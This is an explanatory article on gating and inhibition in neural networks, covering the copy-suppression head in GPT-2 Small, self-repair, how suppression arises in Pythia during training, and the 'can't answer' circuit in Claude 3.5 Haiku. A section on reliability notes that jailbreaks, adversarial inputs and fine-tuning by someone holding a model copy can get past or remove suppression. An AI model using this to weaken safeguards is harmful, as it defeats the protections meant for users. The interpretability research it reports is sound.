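# Gating and inhibition mechanisms for suppressing unwanted outputs in neural networks

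## What inhibition and gating mean in a neural network, and how suppression is tested

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on examples. A language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for everything that might come next, based on the words so far. Some continuations are unwanted because they are clumsy, like a needlessly repeated name, or harmful, like abuse. Trained networks contain parts that make certain continuations less likely, and engineers add more such parts.

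Inhibition is a contribution that lowers another component's activation (the number the component puts out on a given input) or the score of an output. A gate is a component whose state controls whether, or how strongly, another signal passes through. Neither term implies a complete block. An output can still appear after its score falls a long way, and how often it appears depends on how the network turns scores into words.

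### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and editing language models, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

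$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + h_{\text{attn}}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + h_{\text{ffn}}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The term $h_{\text{attn}}$ is the summed output of several attention heads. An attention head copies and transforms information from earlier token positions to the current one. It weights each position by how well a "query" vector computed at the current position matches a "key" vector computed at the other, then sums a third set of vectors using those weights. The term $h_{\text{ffn}}$ comes from a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number produced by the non-linear function is the activation of one neuron. The first matrix determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the second determines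 what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can (up to that rescaling step) split any logit into contributions from individual heads and neurons. Some contributions are negative. A head that writes a vector pointing away from the token "Mary" lowers the logit of "Mary", which is the simplest form of inhibition. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logits are the natural unit for these effects, since a component can easily add or remove a fixed amount of logit but can't easily remove a fixed number of percentage points. The same 2-logit increase may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

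The softmax function makes the conversion. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit $z_i$ and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

### Subtracting, multiplying and replacing

Suppose a network can choose among only three tokens, with logits 4, 3 and 1, and the first is unwanted. Softmax gives it a probability of about 70%. One can lower that probability by subtracting from the token's logit, multiplying the logit by a gate value, or leaving the logit unchanged and triggering another response that scores higher.

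| Change | Logits | Probability of the unwanted token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 1 | about 70% |
| Subtract 3 from its logit | 1, 3, 1 | about 11% |
| Multiply its logit by zero | 0, 3, 1 | about 4% |
| Raise a fourth token to a logit of 8 | 4, 3, 1, 8 | about 2% |

In the multiplication row, a gate value of zero still leaves the unwanted token with a 4% probability, because a logit of zero is just another score. Zero is also an arbitrary score, since adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The logits −1, −2 and −4 therefore give the same prediction as 4, 3 and 1, but multiplying the −1 by zero raises the unwanted token's probability from 70% to about 87%. Gates in real networks mostly act further inside, on activations, where a value of zero does remove one contribution to a logit but leaves the contributions of other components in place.

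In the last row, the unwanted token's logit is still 4, and everything in the network that made it likely is intact. Its probability is lower only because a competing token, such as the opening word of a refusal, has most of the probability. Removing the competing token returns the unwanted token's probability to 70%. "Gate" can also describe this case when a component's state determines whether later components produce the competing response.

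No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero. Software can forbid a token outright by setting its logit to minus infinity, but unwanted content is rarely a matter of one token, and the same word may be harmless in the next sentence. So small probabilities remain, and they add up over a long text. If every token carries an independent 0.1% risk of being the unwanted one, the chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 tokens is

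$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Risks in real text aren't independent, because they cluster in certain conversations, so the figure illustrates the scale of the problem and isn't a forecast. To hold the chance over 1,000 tokens to 1%, the risk per token has to fall to about one in 100,000, which requires subtracting roughly another 4.6 logits at every position.

### Gates as ordinary machinery

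Gates entered neural networks for reasons that had nothing to do with blocking bad outputs. The classic example is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, from the 1990s, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from step to step. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the standard version. Without some optional extra connections, its gates at step $t$ are

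$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i y_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f y_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o y_{t-1} + b_o)$$

and they act on the memory cell $c$ and the output $y$ like this:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $z_t$ is the candidate for new content, $W$, $R$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that the input gate $i$ sets how much new content enters the memory, the forget gate $f$ sets whether the old content stays, and the output gate $o$ sets whether the memory influences the output at this step. If a cell holds 2.0, the forget gate is 0.1, the input gate is 0.9 and the candidate is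 0.5, the cell's new content is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. One tenth of the old value remains, and some always will, because a sigmoid can get close to zero (an input of −5 gives 0.007) but never reaches it.

The first LSTM had no forget gate. Later researchers added one so that the network could reset its own memory. Greff and colleagues compared eight variants of the LSTM in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate was one of its two most critical parts. The gate discards whatever training made it useful to discard, such as an old topic or the count of an open bracket, and its formula does not mark content as good or bad.

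Modern language models mostly use a simpler relative, the gated linear unit. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, defined it as

$$h(X) = (X * W + b) \otimes \sigma(X * V + c)$$

where $X$ is the layer's input, the star stands for a convolution (the same weights slide along the text) and $\otimes$ again multiplies entry by entry. The left factor carries content and the right factor scales it. Part of the motive was selection, letting a layer pass on the words or features relevant to the next word. The other part was trainability. The left factor has no squashing function, so the gradients, the quantities from which training computes each change to the weights, can travel back through many layers without shrinking at each one.

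Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, moved the idea into the feed-forward layers of transformers and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. One of them, SwiGLU, is now common:

$$\text{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)W_2, \qquad \text{Swish}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$$

The results make it hard to think of these gates as valves. On a fill-in-the-gap task, with parameters and computation held equal, the ordinary ungated layer reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). The original sigmoid gate reached 1.663 and SwiGLU 1.636. A "bilinear" version, which multiplies the outputs of two linear maps and has no gate function, reached 1.648, better than the sigmoid gate. Either factor in the bilinear version can be negative or larger than 1, so "open" and "closed" have no clear meaning. Shazeer offered no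 explanation for the results and attributed them to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

A gate is a multiplier that training can put to any use. For a gate to suppress unwanted outputs, the designer has to specify which outputs are unwanted, through training examples, a penalty during training, or a rule that sets the gate.

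### Why inhibition is harder to see than excitation

To find out what a component responds to, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) explains why collecting the inputs that push a unit lowest is a poor way to study inhibition in vision networks that use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes $\max(x, 0)$, which returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An image that drives a unit to −10 therefore gives the same output as one that drives it to −0.1, and the difference has no effect on the rest of the network.

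Negative weights are useful when they cancel excitation that would otherwise activate a unit. Consider a unit that detects bananas and should ignore duck bills, which are also yellow and curved. Suppose a duck's bill supplies 6 units of excitation and 7 of inhibition. The sum is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero. A blank wall supplies neither excitation nor inhibition, so the output is also zero. The output alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but removing the negative weights does, because the unit then outputs 6 for the bill and still outputs zero for the wall.

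Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for images in which total excitation and total inhibition are both large, which they called maximally tense images. They multiplied the activation of each unit in an earlier layer by its gradient (how much the target would change for a small change in that unit), then summed the positive and negative products separately. For a known curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1, the method found images with an exciting curve in one place and a differently oriented, inhibiting curve in another. It also found images in which excitation and inhibition came from the same place, and a heat map over these images explains very little.

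In another test, 48 people each saw six images that strongly excited a feature (an interpretable unit of a network's activity). They then had to pick, from nine new images, the one that would excite the feature most and the one that would inhibit it most. Participants did well on excitation in all three layers tested, but they did significantly better on inhibition in the first layer than in the middle or late ones. In the first layer, the inhibiting image is often the exciting one with its colours reversed, while in deeper layers the two have no visible relation.

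Hamblin and colleagues raise a complication for their own method. Networks often represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so the concepts overlap (superposition), and some negative weights seem only to cancel the resulting crosstalk. In small test networks, squeezing six features into fewer hidden units produced large opposing contributions from inputs that were irrelevant to the feature in question. Strong cancellation is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the network is suppressing anything meaningful. Language models mostly use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which let slightly negative values through, so the asymmetry is weaker there but still present. The same paper notes that softmax can also cause suppression, since one class can lower another's probability at the output with no negative weight between them.

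### What the experiments can prove

Researchers have four main ways of testing a claim such as "this component suppresses that output". The methods establish different things, and people often confuse them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the kind of causal question each can answer, using refusal, when a chat model declines a request, as the running example.

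**Probing** means training a small classifier to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe on layer 12 can predict whether the model will refuse, layer 12 contains information about refusal. This doesn't show that layer 12 computes the refusal or that later layers use the information. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that causes both the refusal and the pattern the probe detected.

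**Ablation** removes or neutralises a component to see what changes. Ablating a suppressor should make the unwanted output more likely rather than less. A crude method is to set the component's activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations, so this can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Substituting the component's average activation is slightly better.

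**Activation patching** replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, a researcher can save an activation while a model runs on "The Louvre is in", then substitute it for the original when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark is meant. A major advantage over ablation is that everything the two prompts share (English, a landmark, a question of place) stays fixed.

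The direction of the swap affects the result. Suppose a behaviour needs components A and B together. Copying a working activation of A into a failing run restores nothing, since B is still wrong, but copying a failing activation of A into a working run breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough alone, restoring one restores the behaviour and damaging one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda treat the restoring test as evidence of what is sufficient, and the breaking test as evidence of what is necessary, on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues define necessity more strictly, as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input. Such a claim requires an explicit model of what else stays fixed, which an average effect over many prompts doesn't supply. The looser sense is enough to show that a component takes part in suppression. The strict sense matters when someone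 claims that a component is *the* safeguard, or that nothing else would do its job.

Self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate when an earlier one is removed, can hide how much the removed component mattered. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If suppressors behave the same way, deleting a head that had been subtracting 2 logits might raise the output by only 0.6, and a careless reader would conclude that the head hardly mattered. The choice of measure can also mislead. The log-probability of the right answer rises both when its own logit goes up and when its rivals' logits go down, so telling promotion from inhibition means looking at the individual logits.

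**Activation steering** changes a model's behaviour by modifying its internal activations while it runs, without altering its weights. Researchers usually add a multiple of a vector, a direction in activation space along which the model represents a concept or behaviour. If adding more of the vector produces more refusals, researchers can use it to control refusal, but this does not show that the model relies on the vector when it refuses without steering. The vector may blend several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and adding it may cause refusals through a pathway the model does not normally use.

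In a pilot count of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. The count is rough because it depends on how one interprets verbs like "encodes" and "mediates". They blame unsettled terminology more than bad experiments, but the count is still a good reason to check which experiment produced any given suppression result.

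### Three tests of reliability

Showing that a mechanism exists does not establish that it can be relied on. Three tests help assess whether it can, and a mechanism can pass one and fail another.

Tests on **ordinary inputs** check whether the mechanism works on the kind of prompt it was found on or built for. They need to measure both how often the unwanted output still appears and how much wanted output is lost, because a network that answers nothing would score perfectly on the first measure. Most published evidence is of this kind, since patching and ablation results strictly apply only to the prompts the researchers used.

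**Unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.** Suppression that works on the test set may fail on paraphrases, other languages, new topics, or text written specifically to get past it. Joshi and colleagues collect cases from earlier work in which an edit to a model stopped working when the prompt was reworded, or a circuit that accounted for a behaviour on the test set proved brittle elsewhere. In their refusal example, showing that an intervention changes refusal under tested conditions does not justify claiming that it will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. Adversarial inputs are a harsher test than unfamiliar ones. An average failure rate of 0.1% may be tolerable when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause failures and use them repeatedly.

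**Later changes to the weights.** Suppression can also be tested by checking whether it survives further training, compression, or deliberate editing by someone who holds a copy of the model. A suppressor inside a network consists of weights like any others, so fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on new data) can unintentionally weaken it if the new data doesn't reinforce it. If the mechanism only subtracted from a score or put a rival response on top, the weights that produce the unwanted output are still there, and changing a few weights may be enough to bring it back. If training removed the ability to produce the output, someone would have to build it again.

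## The attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses repeated words

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Researchers number both from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that this head has one main role throughout the web text they tested. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, L10H7 lowers that word's logit. They call this copy suppression, and they call heads that mainly reduce a model's confidence in particular words "negative heads".

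### From "love" to "war"

A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, but some of GPT-2 Small's earlier layers raise the logits of such words too readily. In the prompt "All's fair in love and", these layers add a vector to the residual stream at "and" that raises the logit of "love". L10H7 computes its query from that residual stream. Because the stream now contains a prediction of "love", the query matches the key at the position of "love", and the head gives that position a large share of its attention. The head then writes a vector that points away from "love", which lowers the word's logit.

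Nothing in this sequence raises the logit of "war". Its probability rises only because the logit of "love" falls. If "love" and "war" were the only candidates, with logits of 5 and 4, softmax would give "love" 73% and "war" 27%. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "love" would swap the two probabilities.

The head's attention therefore gates its inhibition. If the earlier layers predict a word that isn't in the text, the query has no good match and the head subtracts little.

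Ordinary text contains many cases like the proverb. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, but the true next word is "passwords". To find out how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues ranked completions in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, by how much the head affected them. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit to prediction. In a sample from that group, 80% met all three of these conditions: a word from the text was among the ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, that word was one of the two the head attended to most, and it was among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most.

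### What the head attends to and what it writes

Examples can mislead if someone picks the wrong ones, so McDougall and colleagues also studied the head's weights directly. An attention head's calculation splits into two matrices. The query-key matrix, $W_{QK}$, determines which earlier positions the head attends to, and the output-value matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what it writes once it attends there. Multiplying each of them by matrices that represent the vocabulary gives two enormous tables, with a row and a column for each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens:

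$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\,W_{OV}\,E$$

Here $W_U$ is the final matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and $E$ contains, for each token, the output of the model's first feed-forward layer when that token is the input.

In the query-key table, the row for "love" shows how strongly the head would attend to each possible earlier token if the model were predicting "love". Copy suppression requires "love" itself to have the highest score in that row. In 95.72% of the rows, the row's own token has the highest score.

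GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, so the head might be matching similar vectors whether or not anything predicts the token. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with $E$ on both sides, which represents "love" as the current token rather than the next one. The match was much weaker, so the head's attention depends on the prediction.

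In the output-value table, the column for "love" lists how much the head would change each logit if it attended only to "love". For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall furthest in its column, and for 98.86% it is in the lowest 5%. The results on real text are fairly similar. When the head gave an earlier token at least a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "to". One occurrence of "the" hardly changes the chance of another, so the model does little copying of "the" that the head would need to correct.

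The head also suppresses close variants of the word. In 42% of those cases from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but another token was suppressed more. Nine times out of ten, that other token was a variant of the attended one, such as "prison" where the text had "prisons".

### How much of the head this explains

A head that suppresses copies could also do much else. To measure how much else L10H7 does, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything from its output except copy suppression. They kept the output from attending to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently rated most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with averages. They then kept only the part of the remaining output that lowers the logit of the attended token.

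They then compared the model's predictions before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}$$

The share of the head's effect that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar D_{\text{head removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

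where each $\bar D$ is an average divergence from the intact model over many texts, and "removed" means replacing the head's direct effect on the logits with its average. If removing the head moves the predictions by 100 units, keeping only copy suppression leaves them 23.1 units from where they started.

Most of the other 23.1% of the effect is lost by allowing the head only to lower the prediction of the exact token it attends to. That restriction alone preserves 81.1% of the effect, while restricting which earlier tokens count preserves 95.2%. The lost part probably includes some suppression of related tokens, such as lowering "prison" after "prisons", so the 23.1% does not measure time spent on a different job.

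The figure also depends on the test. Many other heads in the last three layers score above 50% on similar tests even though they aren't negative heads, so a score of 50% is weaker evidence than it sounds. When the effect is measured by prediction error instead of divergence, copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net benefit but only 45% of the absolute size of the change on each token. A stricter test, which let the head's attention depend only on how strongly the model was predicting each word in the text, preserved 25% of the effect. This rose to 61% when the researchers included related words and fitted a correction for every token. There is therefore good evidence that copy suppression is L10H7's main role, but it doesn't fully explain how strongly the head acts in a given sentence.

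### Why inhibition helps prediction

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its loss, which for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When "love" is a wrong guess, lowering its probability raises the probability of the other tokens, including the correct one, which reduces the loss.

Lowering a word's probability can also help when it's unclear whether the word is wrong. In a choice between two words, raising the probability of the favourite from 90% to 99% reduces the loss by about 0.1 if the favourite is right and increases it by about 2.3 if it's wrong. A model that is overconfident in words copied from earlier in the text therefore benefits from a mechanism that lowers their probability. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 spreads out the model's predictions and reduces its overconfidence, while most other heads do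 the reverse.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" does not claim to explain why training produced the head. It may have formed to correct overconfidence, or to undo naive copying specifically. It may also offset a bias toward predicting the current token again, which comes from using one matrix for both input and output embeddings. This can't fully explain the head, because weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia, a family of open models that use separate matrices.

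None of this makes L10H7 a safety mechanism. One of the examples in the study is a text about authorities stopping a shipment of cocaine and alcohol. After "cocaine and", the head lowers "cocaine". It does so for the same reason that it lowers "Adobe" elsewhere: the earlier layers predicted the word and the word was already there. The head would do little about an insult that hadn't yet appeared in the text, and it lowers correct repetitions along with incorrect ones. McDougall and colleagues found almost as many completions where L10H7 made the prediction worse as where it made it better, and the head is useful only on average. (Attention heads that help to trigger refusals in chat models are a separate discovery.)

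### When the repeated word is the right answer

L10H7 had puzzled researchers a year earlier. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

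Wang and colleagues attributed most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Three of them, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 prevent the name movers from copying "John" by adding information about the repeated name to the name movers' queries, which makes them attend to it less. This inhibition acts on the name movers' attention, before either name has reached the output.

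The gate can fail because it relies on repetition as a clue. Inserting a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

In this task, L10H7 and another head, L11H10, attended to "Mary" and lowered its logit, even though "Mary" was the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that this was a form of hedging. Copy suppression explains it more fully. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the negative heads lower its logit as they would for any other predicted copy, though not by enough to change the model's top choice. A researcher who had seen only this task might have described L10H7 as a head that lowers the logits of correct answers.

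### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the margin between the two names fell by only 5%, a small drop for heads thought to supply the right name. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the logit of "Mary". The researchers called the eight most influential of these backup heads.

Negative heads also account for part of the recovery. If the name movers add 3 logits to "Mary", the negative heads might subtract 1. Removing the name movers takes away the 3 logits, but also the prediction that the negative heads were suppressing, so the subtraction stops and the logit falls by only 2. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after they removed name movers, and found that the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of total self-repair in this task.

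By contrast, backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. When the copying stops, they attend to the name more and raise its logit. It is unclear exactly what they respond to. Deleting the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit, from the backup heads' input had little effect on most of them.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, because the remaining parts could learn to compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, to test a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of a whole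 attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models while the models processed general text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, and defined self-repair as the gap between the expected and the observed change:

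$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually partial, and for the same head it could range from almost complete to barely any depending on the token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

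Some of the repair comes from a small number of neurons in the final feed-forward layer. Many of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the head was removed, much as the negative heads do in the naming task. In Meta's Llama-7B, the most active neuron made up for at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, the neurons involved varied by token, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

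### Repair by arithmetic alone

Part of what looks like compensation involves no other head or neuron. Before computing logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream with an operation called LayerNorm, which divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Heads that predict the same token tend to write vectors pointing in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the stream. The divisor falls to $S'$, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head whose output passes straight to the final step, Rushing and Nanda derive

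$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a correct token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$. Dividing by the smaller $S'$ restores nearly 0.2 of the missing 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. The estimate uses only the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect. It also caps the offset on each token at between 0 and 100% of that effect, because the uncapped ratios can be too extreme to be meaningful. They warn that, with this cap, 30% could partly mean that LayerNorm's contribution exceeds the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters,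 not as a precise measurement. It can't be added to the 39% from the naming task, because that figure is a share of the repair rather than of a head's direct effect.

The name "self-repair" is slightly misleading because it suggests that networks have learned to recover from damage they never encounter in normal use. A suppressor losing its target or a divisor shrinking would produce the effect without such learning, although neither explains the backup heads.

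### Why removal gives a misleading measure

Self-repair can hide much of a component's role. For example, the name movers supply most of the logit for "Mary", but the 5% drop after their removal makes them look almost irrelevant.

Two attention heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, perform copy suppression one layer apart. McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10 partly compensates when L10H7 is removed. L10H7 normally lowers a predicted word first, which weakens the prediction L11H10 receives and so reduces how much L11H10 suppresses it. Without L10H7, the full prediction reaches L11H10, which suppresses it more. The unwanted word's score therefore rises by less than L10H7 had been subtracting.

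One way to search for important components is to remove them one at a time and keep those whose removal hurts performance. This method can miss negative heads, because removing one tends to improve performance on the naming task. The resulting description of the network would include the copying but not the inhibition that limits it.

A component's direct effect can also mislead, because a later layer may cancel most of it. Researchers get a better picture by reporting both the direct effect and the effect of removal, by holding later components fixed while they remove the one of interest, and by removing suspected substitutes together. Rushing and Nanda add that the damage to past work may be limited. Most repair is partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so removal usually still identifies the important ones, though it is much less reliable for measuring how important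 each one is.

### Copying develops before suppression

The experiments described so far used fully trained models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) instead followed the naming task through training, using copies of the Pythia models that their developers had saved at intervals. Early in training, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters all came to prefer the repeated name, "John", and scored below chance at choosing between the two names. Later in training, they got almost every sentence right. When accuracy was lowest, the model's top prediction was usually neither name, so the result concerns only which of the two it rated higher. In the 160-million-parameter model, general prediction error on a fixed sample of text fell throughout training, so this usual measure of progress did not reveal the problem.

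Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to copying that came before suppression. They selected heads that seemed to favour the repeated name at the low point, then tested them on new names and sentences. When they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from sentences without repetition, the preference moved towards the right name in all three models. In a separate test, they changed only the name that the heads received from its first mention, and the heads' support shifted to the substituted name. This is good evidence that the heads were copying names, rather than raising John's logit regardless of which name they received.

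To study suppression, the researchers found the head that contributed most to the right answer in each finished model and traced it back through training. At the low point, this head in the 160-million-parameter model gave under 1% of its attention to the second "John", and its direct effect on John's logit was about −0.03. After a thousand more training steps the figures were 85% and −1.3, and by the end of training they were 93% and −6.2.

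In the most telling experiment, Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's weights from the finished model into the same head at the low point and left everything else unchanged.

| Pythia model | Low point (of 143,000 steps) | Right name preferred, before | Right name preferred, after | Share of the eventual improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | step 2,000 | 32% | 69% | 35% |
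| 410 million | step 2,000 | 29% | 89% | 68% |
| 1 billion | step 1,000 | 36% | 81% | 41% |

The last column uses the difference between the two names' logits. One head's learned weights were enough to reverse the early preference on many prompts, but no single head accounts for the whole recovery. The finished models also don't depend entirely on the suppressing head. When its output was replaced by an average, they still chose the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases.

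To compare the timing more directly, the researchers applied the same test to groups of copying and suppressing heads in another 160-million-parameter model with more frequent checkpoints. The copying heads were measurably harmful by step 1,800, but the suppressing heads did not become reliably helpful until step 6,000. The copying heads' harmful effect shrank later in training, and in the official 160-million-parameter model the same group eventually became useful, so suppression does not merely cover up copying that stays the same.

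The suppressing heads in this study lower the wrong name's score, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the right name's score, so the results don't directly show how L10H7 formed. Two independently trained GPT-2 models and OLMo, another open model, showed related reversals during training, but Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that the same mechanism caused them. Newer models also contain heads that lower the scores of particular answers. In a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads that help shift preference away from the original answer when "not" is added to the question, although that is a different task.

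It is still unclear why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useful only once the model has learned to copy, or the order may come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin suggest changing how copying develops during training and checking whether suppression also changes.

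## The default "I can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, a group of "I can't answer" features is active by default in a conversation, and other features have to inhibit them before the model gives an answer. The negative heads in GPT-2 Small, by contrast, become active when the model is about to repeat a word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the Haiku circuit and connected it to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false information.

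Training on ordinary text encourages hallucination. When the researchers gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without formatting it as a conversation, the model continued with "Pickleball". Batkin is an invented name, but a sentence like that usually does end with a sport, so any sport is a better prediction than an admission of ignorance. Anthropic fine-tunes its models to avoid such guesses in conversation. When the same question came from a user, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Researchers call this abstention: the model declines because it lacks the information. (Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour.)

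### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues worked with features instead. They trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the output. An attribution graph is a diagram of the strongest connections.

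The graph for the Batkin question contained two competing pathways. Features related to sports pushed the model to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it to begin with "I apologize". The model apologized, but the sport pathway was still active.

The "can't answer" features are on by default because features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate them. "Unknown name" features strengthen them further. The "unknown name" features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because the pieces of the name and a general "first names" feature activate them.

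When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features for Jordan had activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these inhibited the "can't answer" features. The model replied "Basketball".

Leaving out the "unknown name" features, a rough sketch of the gate is

$$c = \max(0,\; d - k)$$

where $c$ is the activity of the "can't answer" features, $d$ is the default input from the conversation and $k$ is the inhibition from "known" features. With invented numbers, if $d$ is 5, an unknown name with $k = 0$ leaves $c$ at 5, and the model abstains. A famous name with $k = 6$ brings $c$ to zero. A moderately familiar name with $k = 4$ leaves $c$ at 1, which may be too weak to stop an answer.

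### Interventions in both directions

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing features in Haiku. When they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features during the Batkin question, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

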